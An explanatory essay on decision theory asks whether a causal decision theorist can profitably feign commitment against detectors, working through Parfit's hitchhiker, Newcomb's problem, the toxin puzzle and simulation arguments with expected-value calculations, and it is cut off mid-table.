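# Can a causal decision theorist feign commitment in games where others can detect it?

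## What is feigned commitment, and in which games does it matter?

In game theory and the philosophy of rational choice, a commitment is a state or arrangement that makes an agent carry out an act later, even if the act would no longer benefit the agent by then. A reputation for commitment is often valuable. Banks lend to people they expect to repay, and partners take on joint work with people they expect to do their half. An agent who feigns commitment gives others the evidence a committed agent would give, without being committed, and hopes for the same treatment.

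The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take the agent to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The driver cannot enforce the deal once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

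Once the agent is in the city, she is safe, the driver cannot undo the rescue, and paying would only cost her $1,000. If she always chooses the act that has the best outcome for her at the time, she keeps the money. She foresees this while she is still in the desert, so when she promises to pay, she is saying something she believes is false. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, the driver notices and leaves her there. She then misses out on $1,000,000 because she could not convincingly promise to pay $1,000.

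In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that the stranded motorist in his own example could not simply decide, in the desert, to pay. The motorist cannot lie, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away, and he is "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Deciding to keep his promise would be good for him, since the other driver would then trust him. But he knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he will not pay, and Parfit holds that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To pay, the motorist would need to be a different sort of person when he got home.

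*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online explainer of the case, points out that the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces. To a hitchhiker who values survival at $1,000,000, raising the chance of rescue by more than a tenth of a percentage point is worth more than the $1,000.

### Real and feigned commitments

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) why an agent might want to limit her own options. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000. Saying so would not convince the seller, so the buyer makes a recorded and enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling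 reasoned that true things are easier to prove than false ones, so a bargainer who wants others to believe something about his incentives does well to make it true.

Schelling applied the same idea to promises. A corporation's legal "right" to be sued looks like a burden when a suit arrives, but without it few people would lend to the company or sign a contract with it. In his account, a promise is necessary whenever an agreement leaves one side with an incentive to cheat, as in the hitchhiker's case.

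The buyer's bet is a commitment device, meaning something that creates a real commitment, such as a contract, a bond or a change to the agent itself. The forfeit makes standing firm profitable for the buyer, so when a commitment rests on a penalty, "would no longer pay" has to mean "would no longer pay if there were no penalty". Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, reserve "commitment device" for deliberate actions and so exclude emotions, which other scholars include. They also separate objective commitments, which rest on costs outside the agent, from subjective ones, which rest on how the agent values the action itself, and they argue that signals arising from objective commitments are more reliable. A seller can inspect a contract, for example, while the hitchhiker has to rely on her character.

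Parfit gives an extreme case of a change to the agent. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and threats stop working on him. When the robber tortures him, the man begs for more. Someone who hadn't taken the drug could try to fake this irrationality, but he would have to keep it up under torture, and the robber has a strong reason to test him.

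The robber, the seller and the driver each want to know whether a commitment is credible. Slantchev (2005), in *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, explains credible commitment as the ability to make credible promises and threats. Credibility therefore depends on the audience as well as on the agent. If the house buyer kept his bet secret, he would be committed, but he would have given up his flexibility for nothing. Feigned commitment is the reverse case, in which the audience believes the agent is bound but he is not. Parfit described a person who appears trustworthy but remains never self-denying. This person gets into mutually profitable agreements, keeps most of his promises to protect the appearance, and breaks the ones he can break in secret. When he breaks them he reneges, which means he fails to do what others took him to be committed to doing. Schelling also saw the possibility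 of feigning commitment, but had doubts about it. Someone making a threat might pretend to want revenge enough to outweigh his own losses, but Schelling thought this option "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful".

The detector is whoever judges whether an agent is committed and treats the agent accordingly. A detector's accuracy depends on t, the probability that it accepts a committed agent, and f, the probability that it accepts an agent who only feigns commitment. The most natural reading of a driver's "99% accuracy" is t = 0.99 and f = 0.01, although a single figure does not strictly determine both.

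Feigned commitment matters little in many games. If the players will meet again, or if a court will enforce the deal, keeping one's word may be the better choice anyway. Feigning becomes a serious option when an agent gains more from being accepted than it would lose by doing the promised act, and when the act comes after the detector can no longer take back the reward.

### Two theories of choice and two games

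Philosophers disagree about how an agent in such a game should reason. According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives compact formulas, with A for the act and U for the utility that results:

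EDT: choose the act a that maximizes E(U | A = a)

CDT: choose the act a that maximizes E(U(a))

The EDT formula gives the average utility among cases in which the agent does a. The CDT formula gives the average utility there would be if an outside intervention set the act to a and changed only what the act causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. Getting heads on one toss is evidence that the next toss will also be heads, but doesn't cause it to be. EDT counts such evidence in favour of an act, while CDT ignores it.

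The two theories agree in most decisions but disagree in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already predicted her choice, putting the million in the opaque box if she was expected to take only that box and leaving it empty otherwise.

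An evidential decision theorist compares the expected value of each choice, conditional on her making it. Given that she takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expected value is $990,000. Given that she takes both, it is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. A causal decision theorist takes both, because her choice cannot alter what is already in the box, and taking both yields exactly $1,000 more however likely the box is to be full. With these sums, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the two theories disagree even when the predictor is far from perfect.

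Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sides with CDT but notes that fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus. The problem is useful here because it resembles the desert case. The predictor is the detector, the million dollars is the reward for being accepted, and the $1,000 left behind is the price of keeping the commitment.

The other basic game is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose once, separately, whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the payoffs as follows.

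| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R (reward) | S (sucker) |
| **You defect** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. Defecting gets a player T instead of R if the other cooperates, and P instead of S if the other defects. Defection is better either way, so two players who reason like this both defect and get P, although both prefer R.

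In the bare game, neither player can observe anything about the other beforehand. Suppose instead that both can, and that some players cooperate only with people they take to be cooperators. A defector who passes for a cooperator then collects T, the best payoff in the table. Schelling argued that in a game with this structure, at least one side must be able to bind itself so that the other can safely move first, and that if both move at once, both need enforceable promises. A player who feigns such a promise gets its benefits without being bound by it, provided the other side believes it.

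### What the detector reads

"Detecting commitment" can mean at least four things. The simplest detector reads a signal that the agent sends, such as a spoken promise, a steady voice or a signed document. In principle, an agent can send the signal without being committed, but some signals are hard to fake in practice. Parfit's motorist, for example, can't make a false promise convincingly because a blush gives the lie away.

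Other detectors try to read the agent's disposition, a settled tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) represents Newcomb's problem with a diagram in which the agent's disposition causes both her act and the prediction. When a causal decision theorist deliberates, she cuts the arrow from disposition to act and treats the act as free, so she can hope to be read as a one-boxer and still take both boxes. Pretending to have the disposition would not fool an accurate detector. She would have to acquire it and then lose it before it made her take only one box. A disposition that is sure to disappear before she acts is not a commitment, even though the detector read it correctly.

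A detector may instead predict the future act. If the prediction is infallible, nobody who will renege can pass, however sincere she looks and whatever her disposition on the day. But the feasible predictors Neal describes examine people, look into their histories and exploit statistical patterns, and a person who knows the patterns might imitate them. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. She could not then tell whether she was the real chooser or the simulation that determines what goes in the box, so he thinks even CDT recommends taking one box.

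Finally, the detector may read the agent's program. The online post *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* discusses a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the player submits code, a human reads it and fills the boxes, and the code then makes the choice. People who disagree about the original problem agree that in this one the player should submit a program that takes one box. The player cannot feign commitment if the reader understands the code and the code that was read is the code that runs.

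Detecting lies is easily confused with predicting behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce their driver as a lie detector but soon describe her as predicting whether the agent will pay. These abilities lead to different results when a hitchhiker sincerely expects to pay but won't. A lie detector would pass him because he isn't lying, while an accurate predictor would turn him away. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this case by assuming that their agents know what they would do in the city, and Parfit excludes it by stipulating that his motorist would not believe himself trustworthy unless he were.

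### When the agent chooses

Timing matters as much as what is detected. An agent who chooses before the detector looks can still change what it will find. She can commit herself by signing a contract or forming a habit, or she can rehearse a convincing manner. Each of these would causally affect the verdict, so CDT compares real and feigned commitment as ways to get the same reward. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem at the moment the predictor has gathered her information. Before then, the agent can influence whether the million goes into the box, and Burgess concludes that the agent needs to commit herself to taking one box. That follows if the predictor cannot be fooled, but otherwise looking committed might be enough. Neal insists that participants get ample time to think after the boxes are filled, because thinking done earlier might affect the prediction.

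It is too late to feign commitment once the detector has gathered its evidence. The agent in the standard Newcomb problem is already at this stage. She does not know the verdict and cannot change it, but her act is still evidence about it, which is why EDT and CDT disagree. An agent may also be unsure whether the detector has gathered its evidence yet. Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, treats the problem as a game in which the agent assigns a probability to the order of moves, and finds that she takes one box if her confidence in the predictor exceeds a threshold and both boxes otherwise.

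When the agent already knows the verdict, her act cannot even give her evidence about it. This is true of the hitchhiker once she reaches the city, and of a player in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and she can see the million. CDT and EDT then agree that the hitchhiker should keep the $1,000. She can still renege, but she can no longer feign commitment. Her chance to do that was in the desert, while the driver was still deciding, and with f = 0.01 it would have worked one time in a hundred.

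## When does causal decision theory recommend pretending, and when real commitment?

Before the detector has gathered its evidence, CDT ranks pretending and real commitment like any other acts, by the expected value of their effects. It has no separate rule against pretence, so dishonesty itself counts against pretending only if the agent dislikes lying.

Nate Soares has argued that Newcomb-like problems are common in ordinary life because people constantly leak information about their strategies through their faces. DiGiovanni (2023) replies in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that bluffing at poker is a familiar kind of causal manipulation, in which a player controls her expression to send signals that benefit her.

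*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) models a binding commitment as a causal intervention that fixes an agent's decision rule before the game begins. In its example, a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so without a commitment the follower expects top and plays left, and the leader gets a payoff of 2. If the leader visibly fixes her rule at bottom, the follower's best response is to play right, and the leader gets 3.

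To feign this commitment, the leader would need a second, hidden intervention that restores her freedom. The follower would still play right, and the leader could play top and get more than 3. Mishra and colleagues use a similar sequence in a prisoner's dilemma, where an outsider shows one prisoner a change in the payoffs and reverses it before the other prisoner chooses.

### What each option is worth

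Suppose acceptance is worth B to the agent, and doing the promised act later costs her k. Putting on a convincing show costs s, and a commitment device costs c. She pays s or c whether or not the detector accepts her, while k falls due only if it does. With t and f as the detector's acceptance rates for committed agents and pretenders, her options are worth the following:

Feigned commitment: fB − s

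Real commitment: t(B − k) − c

Open refusal: 0

Feigning beats real commitment when

(t − f)B < tk + c − s

The left side is the value of the extra chance of acceptance that real commitment brings, and the right side is how much more the agent gives up by committing than by pretending. A more accurate detector raises the left side, and a larger promise or a more expensive device raises the right.

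For the hitchhiker, B is $1,000,000, k is $1,000, t is 0.99 and f is 0.01. If pretending and committing are both free, pretending is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and real commitment is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. Pretending would be better only if f exceeded about 0.989, and then the driver could hardly tell a pretender from a committed hitchhiker. At the original value of f, the hitchhiker should be willing to pay up to $979,010 for a working commitment device.

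This result is lopsided because the driver asks for so little. The table varies the price, with t fixed at 0.99, B fixed at $1,000,000, and no other costs.

| Later cost k | Value of real commitment | Feigning wins if f exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $989,010 | 0.989 |
| $100,000 | $891,000 | 0.891 |
| $500,000 | $495,000 | 0.495 |
| $990,000 | $9,900 | 0.0099 |

In the last row, feigning is the better choice even against the original driver, because $10,000 is more than $9,900. When a driver demands nearly everything the rescue is worth, the hitchhiker has a reason to try to fool her, however small the chance of success.

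*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives almost the same figures for Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent expects $11,000, or $990,010 if it can first bind itself to take one box whenever the opaque box is full. Leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box is equivalent to the hitchhiker paying the driver. Both figures are exactly $1,000 higher than the hitchhiker's because the Newcomb agent can take that $1,000 whether or not the detector accepts the agent.

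Some detectors punish pretenders as well as turning them away. If the agent loses p when the detector rejects her, feigning is worth fB − (1 − f)p − s. For the hitchhiker, this falls below zero once p exceeds about $10,101, and she would then do better to refuse openly. The penalty may also hit committed agents whom the detector misjudges. A penalty of $10,101 costs a committed agent about $101 in expectation when t = 0.99 but about $4,040 when t = 0.6, so harsh penalties suit detectors that rarely reject committed agents.

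By contrast, a penalty that the agent would face after reneging can serve as a commitment device. If the penalty for breaking her promise in the city is worse for her than losing $1,000, she would rather pay the driver, so she is no longer pretending when she promises to pay.

The hitchhiker may have no commitment device, since the desert has no lawyer and no way to post a bond. She must then choose between feigning commitment and refusing. If feigning is free, it is the better choice whenever f is above zero, and even f = 0.001 makes the attempt worth $1,000. If feigning costs s, f has to exceed s/B. CDT therefore recommends that a hitchhiker without a device promise payment as convincingly as she can, although the attempt will fail 99 times in 100. Her expected payoff is far below $989,010, but it is the best she can get without a device.

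The hitchhiker may have some control over f. DiGiovanni suggests that seriously considering an antisocial act produces the small facial movement that makes others distrust you. If so, she has a causal reason to avoid thinking about what she will do in the city, since each percentage point she adds to f is worth $10,000. These sums treat t and f as fixed, though a detector that expects pretence may change its standards.

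### Why the agent cannot simply decide to comply

Even if a free commitment is worth $989,010, deciding to pay instead of pretending is harder for the hitchhiker than it sounds. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) explains why. In the puzzle, a billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner you fully trust will check for the intention at midnight. If you have it, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m., and after that you are free to change your mind.

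You can't get the money by planning to leave the toxin alone, because then you don't intend to drink it, and the scanner will detect that. Planning to form the intention tonight and drop it after midnight would, in Kavka's view, be at most an intention to intend. Telling yourself as midnight approaches that you will drink the toxin doesn't help either, because an intention is not an inner command.

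A commitment device would solve the problem. For example, you could sign an agreement to give all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't drink the toxin, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. As long as the threat of the penalty made you drink, you would never suffer the penalty itself. You would be ill for a day and a millionaire afterwards. However, the billionaire's contract forbids outside incentives, hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

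Kavka treats intentions as dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink, but when the afternoon comes you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. He argues that a large reward can't enable you to intend something against your reasons for acting, just as it can't enable you to believe something against your evidence. He allows an exception for unusual people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. For them, breaking the promise would presumably be bad in itself.

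A CDT agent has the same problem as Parfit's motorist, because she can predict herself. In the toxin puzzle, she knows at midnight that she will follow CDT and not drink in the afternoon, so she cannot form the intention to drink. The hitchhiker likewise cannot form the intention to pay. Deciding to pay is therefore not enough, and she needs a commitment device that changes either her incentives in the city or how she will make the choice there.

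Pretence doesn't help the agent in Kavka's story either, because the scanner reads the intention itself, so f is zero. The hitchhiker is slightly better off, because her driver occasionally makes a mistake.

According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely but not universally agree that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form the intention to drink just by making a decision. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen approached the puzzle by considering how rationally forming an intention relates to rationally carrying it out. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticises both of their responses. The dispute matters here because, if rationally forming an intention made it rational to follow through, an agent could easily commit herself and would seldom need to feign commitment.

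*Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* argues that the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem both show that a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. Someone who expects to meet the predictor next week has a reason to intend to take one box. But once the predictor has filled the opaque box or left it empty, the causal decision theorist sees no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

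### Changing oneself before the detector looks

An agent who can't commit by signing a contract might still be able to commit by altering herself. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, uses "binding" for an extreme version of this, in which you turn your future self into an automaton that is sure to take one box. He considers it uncontroversial that you should do this if you can, provided you know about the problem before the predictor makes her prediction. Your future self then takes one box, but Schwarz insists that she merely executes the plan and does not decide to. On this account, CDT still recommends taking both boxes to anyone who is still choosing.

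The change that CDT recommends is oddly limited, since it covers only predictions that the agent can still influence. The Arbital entry *Son of CDT* describes a CDT agent writing the code for a successor that will face Newcomb's problem. If the predictor will examine the successor, the agent writes a program that takes one box, because the code will then cause the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor has already examined the original agent and worked out what the successor will do, the code comes too late to influence the prediction, and the successor takes both boxes. Any agents that the successor builds keep the same cutoff, treating a prediction as within their influence only if the predictor's information about them comes causally after the first CDT agent wrote its code.

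*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose a programmer can change the original after the copying but before the game. If the copy cooperates with probability p, the original gets 2p by cooperating and 2p + 1 by defecting, so CDT recommends making it defect. But if the programmer can make the change before the copying, the copy will inherit it. The original then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so CDT recommends making it cooperate.

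The detector's evidence may predate any chance the agent had to modify herself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. Throughout her life, CDT then recommends taking both boxes, because nothing she does can change the evidence.

When a choice is correlated with a bad outcome, CDT recommends committing in advance to avoid that choice only if the commitment would help prevent the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a fictional lesion that gives people both a love of smoking and lung cancer, where smoking itself is harmless. They imagine a CDT agent who is offered the chance to bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes her prediction, and to bind herself to give up smoking before the cancer spreads. She accepts the first offer because her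 commitment will influence the prediction, but rejects the second because it would have no effect on the lesion.

Burgess advises committing to one box before the predictor has her information, but in *The Newcomb Problem* he defends taking both boxes afterwards. The usual argument for taking one box at the later stage is that, given that you took it, you could expect to find a probable million. Burgess points out that this evidence is hypothetical while you are still deliberating, since you would have it only if you had already taken one box. Expectations based on the evidence you do have favour both boxes, whatever you currently believe about the contents.

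Yudkowsky and Soares object that the correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. CDT recommends that an agent stop using CDT for future problems of this kind as soon as she can, but keep using it in problems already under way. They report that Burgess and the philosopher James Joyce accept this inconsistency over time as rational, but they reject it themselves. They add that committing separately for each problem takes foresight and can use up resources. If committing is rational, they argue, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had committed. Under their own functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever something computes it, including in the driver's model of her. She therefore pays in the city without needing a commitment device.

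DiGiovanni compares the objection to a complaint about consequentialism, that people who constantly calculate consequences produce worse ones. A consequentialist can respond by following rules while still holding that good consequences are what make acts right. Similarly, a CDT agent can commit herself where the commitment will influence others, without accepting non-causal reasons anywhere else. In the discussion below the post, a commenter argued that CDT agents who keep committing themselves end up, in effect, adopting the rival theory. DiGiovanni replied that an agent benefits when others observe her and treat her better as a result, but not from acting as if she had shaped their beliefs when she never had the opportunity.

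This seems a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but a weaker answer to the problem of foresight. A CDT agent who has never thought about hitchhiking arrives in the desert uncommitted. Following CDT is then worth $10,000 to her, when a little preparation might have been worth $989,010.

It may be hard to say where pretending stops and changing oneself begins. DiGiovanni considers a job candidate who resolves to be bold. Her resolution gives her a confident manner, which impresses the interviewer, and acting boldly at the start strengthens her confidence for the rest of the interview. Chris Leong, a more sceptical commenter on the post, argued that trying to convince poker opponents that you won't fold is not the same as definitely not folding, and that trying to cultivate a habit is not yet being the kind of person who has it. A half-formed habit might raise the agent's chance of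 acceptance to between f and t. If the habit gives way once she has the reward, it has only made her pretence more convincing.

It is less clear whether an agent should bind herself in advance for problems she has no reason to expect. Schwarz describes a case, Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if it finds that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge case. Those who have bound themselves to take one box in the original get $1,000, and those who would have taken both get $1,001,000. If the predictions are always right and an agent will face one of these two problems, binding herself gives the higher expected payoff only if the original is at least very slightly more likely than the Revenge. Schwarz sees no grounds for assuming that it is.

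One of his readers objected that people often reward trustworthiness and hardly ever punish it. The objection is reasonable for everyday life, where a reputation for keeping promises usually helps. But it depends on which detectors an agent is likely to meet, and a causal decision theorist would want to know that before recommending a permanent change of character.

### When the detector simulates the agent

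These calculations all assume that the agent knows whether the detector has finished examining her. If the detector works by simulating her, she may not know this, because she cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one. Neal reaches this conclusion by assuming that consciousness depends on how a system functions, not on what it is made of, so the simulated participant is conscious too.

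This changes what CDT recommends. If the person choosing is the real participant, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With even odds of being either, one box is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

By the same calculation, taking one box is better as long as she thinks there is more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance that she is the simulation.

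*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online post that makes the same argument, drew the objection that CDT cannot allow a choice to affect an earlier prediction. Its author replied that the predictor first scans the participant and runs the simulation, in which the simulated participant chooses. The predictor then fills the box, and the real participant chooses last. Only the simulated choice influences the prediction, and it does so forward in time, as causes normally do.

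A more serious doubt is whether the simulated participant would care what happens to the real one. The simulation will probably end soon after she chooses, and she will never spend the money. If she doesn't care about her counterpart, she should choose as though she were real, and CDT again recommends both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither can be sure which one she is. The online post also assumes that she would care, but concedes that the argument may fail at this point.

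The same argument applies to the hitchhiker if the driver's simulation includes her arrival in the city. At the cash machine, she can't be certain whether she is the real hitchhiker or the simulated one. Paying wastes $1,000 if she is real, but refusing leaves her real counterpart in the desert if she is simulated. A CDT agent who cares about that counterpart would pay, without needing a contract or a change of character.

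Someone who feigns commitment plans to comply while the detector is watching and renege once it has stopped, so she needs to know when it has stopped. A convincing simulation also hides this from her, but a flawed one might contain some detail that made her almost certain when she was real. She would then have a causal reason to renege. If she could also recognise the simulation, she could comply there and keep the money when she was really in the city.

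The argument doesn't require a nearly perfect detector. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor with 75% accuracy, who flips a coin. On tails she simulates the agent and fills the box according to the result, and on heads she fills it at random. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should then assign a probability of 1/4 or 1/3 to being in the simulation. CDT recommends taking one box either way, with an expected gain over taking both of $249,250 at 1/4 or about $332,667 at 1/3. The agent would also have preferred this policy in advance, when taking one box was worth $750,000 in expectation and taking both was worth $251,000.

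Cooper and colleagues prove that if the other parties' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, one can assign the agent beliefs about being a simulation under which CDT permits the policy that is best in advance, though it may permit others too. If their behaviour instead jumps suddenly, as it would with a detector that accepts only agents who are certain to comply, then in some cases no reasonable assignment of such beliefs always works.

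Neal also finds that cheating can pay slightly when the predictor runs several simulations. With three simulations and a majority vote, the average payoff is highest if the real and simulated participants each take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, and both boxes otherwise. A single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the vote, so the real participant can occasionally take the extra $1,000, which gains her an average of eight cents over always taking one box.

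Neal thinks simulating a human in detail is far beyond present technology, and perhaps beyond any possible technology. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with an accurate prediction of her even when nobody simulates her. Neal disagrees when the prediction is based on statistics about how similar people have chosen. These statistics contain no copy of the agent that could be making the choice, so he thinks CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

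## What does evidential decision theory say about the same choice?

EDT and CDT disagree about the hitchhiker's payment only if she has to choose whether to pay before she learns the driver's decision. In the original story she learns it first, since she reaches the cash machine only if the driver has taken her there. Suppose instead that she has a phone with a banking app. The driver questions her, studies her face, decides whether to take her, and walks back to the car without telling her. She then chooses whether to authorise the $1,000 payment. If she does, the money leaves her account whatever the driver has decided, and the driver won't find out what she did until they are in the city.

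As before, the driver accepts 99% of people who will pay and 1% of people who won't. An evidential decision theorist compares how well she can expect to do given each act:

Authorising the payment: 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $989,000

Keeping the money: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The evidential hitchhiker authorises the $1,000 payment without needing a contract or bond. A causal decision theorist reneges, because nothing she does on her phone can change the probability that the driver has already accepted her, and keeping the money leaves her $1,000 better off whether he has or not. The driver can usually foresee these choices, so the evidential hitchhiker gets a lift 99 times in 100 and the causal one gets a lift once in 100.

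EDT recommends paying whenever (t − f)B is greater than k. With these figures, that only requires the driver to be a little over a tenth of a percentage point more likely to accept people who will pay than people who won't. The evidential hitchhiker can therefore promise sincerely to almost any driver who detects payers better than chance, because she knows she will keep her word.

Supporters of EDT often take such results as an argument for the theory, since its followers end up richer. In *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) replies that for almost any two theories, someone can construct cases in which one does better on average than the other. He describes a case with several stages of choice in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

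### When the agent already knows the verdict

If the driver announces the verdict before the hitchhiker picks up her phone, EDT's recommendation changes. The hitchhiker is then in the same position as in the original story, where EDT and CDT both recommend keeping the money. The driver can predict this too, so the evidential hitchhiker's prospects fall from $989,000 to $10,000.

The transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure. The agent can see inside both boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who sees both boxes full can take $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and EDT and CDT each recommend taking the larger amount. The predictor usually foresees this, so agents who follow either theory rarely see both boxes full.

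MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli trace how EDT's advice changes when the agent can see the prediction in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent's act is evidence about the rule she follows, the rule is evidence about the prediction, and the prediction determines whether the million is there. Once she has seen the prediction, her act gives her no further evidence about it. In this version, the predictor has to predict what the agent would do on seeing a full box, because an agent could falsify any prediction of the act itself by taking one box only when the million was missing.

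*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) formally models the transparent problem and concludes, contrary to the usual verdict, that EDT still recommends taking one box. MacDermott and his co-authors get that answer only from a modified EDT, in which the agent evaluates rules for choosing and does not condition on what she has seen.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that leaving the $1,000 behind is equivalent to paying the driver in the city, yet some philosophers feel that one should pay the driver and take both boxes. They suggest that the wording may be responsible, since one story emphasizes money left in a box while the other emphasizes death in the desert and betraying someone who saved your life. Schwarz found more consistency in an undergraduate class. Many of the students who took one box in the ordinary problem agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning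 also supported taking one box when both were transparent. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the predictor will supply the million, which is different from EDT's reasoning.

### Paying not to know

Since EDT gives better results when the verdict is hidden, an evidential decision theorist would pay to keep it hidden. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine her buying a blindfold before she faces the transparent boxes. If the predictor foresees the blindfold and predicts what she will do while wearing it, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold she expects $11,000, so the blindfold is worth up to $979,000 to her. A causal decision theorist would pay nothing for it, because she takes both boxes whether or not she can see inside them.

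This looks odd because information is normally worth having, or at worst useless. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) cites I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. One of its conditions is that the agent's acts do not alter the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about. This condition fails for an evidential decision theorist facing a predictor, because the million is much more probable given one act than given the other.

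Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that an agent could expect to suffer from learning more. They regard information as a tool, which an agent can ignore if she expects it to mislead her. But seeing the million hurts the agent only because the predictor knows that she will look and what she will do when she sees it. A bank clerk can have a similar reason not to learn the combination of the safe, since she is safer if robbers know that she doesn't know it. CDT would also recommend paying for that kind of ignorance, because it influences the robbers. EDT is peculiar in that the agent may still want the blindfold after the predictor has filled the boxes and left.

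### Is pretending good news?

While the driver is still watching, the hitchhiker can also fake sincerity, and in the original desert case EDT gives her as much reason to do so as CDT does. In that case she learns the verdict before she has to pay. Suppose she knows that she will renege in the city. If she speaks nervously, the driver is certain to turn her away, and if she speaks calmly, the chance of a lift is 1%. The calm voice is worth $10,000 under CDT because of its effect on the driver, and the same under EDT because people like her who speak calmly get a lift 1% of the time. Both theories subtract the disutility of the performance, and both rank a working commitment device much higher.

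The two theories agree here because the hitchhiker knows what type of person she is. If she didn't, a calm voice might also be evidence that she was trustworthy, and EDT would count that as a reason to speak calmly.

Philosophers usually discuss this problem through the smoking lesion, in which a gene or lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Noah Topper gives figures for it in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. The gene is present in 75% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and cancer develops in 80% of people with the gene and 20% of those without it. Smoking adds 5 units of utility and cancer subtracts 100. A smoker therefore has a 65% chance of cancer and an expected utility of −60, compared with −26 for a non-smoker. EDT appears to recommend not smoking, although smoking does no harm in this story.

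The standard reply is the tickle defence, associated with the philosopher Ellery Eells. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* explains that the gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, which they can notice (the "tickle") before they decide. Suppose the desire reveals perfectly who has the gene. A person who feels it already knows that her chance of cancer is 80%, so she can expect −75 if she smokes and −80 if she doesn't. EDT then recommends smoking, as CDT does.

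A signal that nobody sees separates the two theories more clearly than the calm voice. Imagine that trustworthy hitchhikers tend to make a vow of honesty aloud in the empty desert, hours before any car arrives. The vow has no effect on their later manner or behaviour. Half of all hitchhikers are trustworthy, and 90% of these make the vow, compared with 30% of the others. A hitchhiker who doesn't know her own type can then reason as follows:

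| | Chance that she is trustworthy | Chance of a lift |
|---|---|---|
| She makes the vow | 75% | 74.5% |
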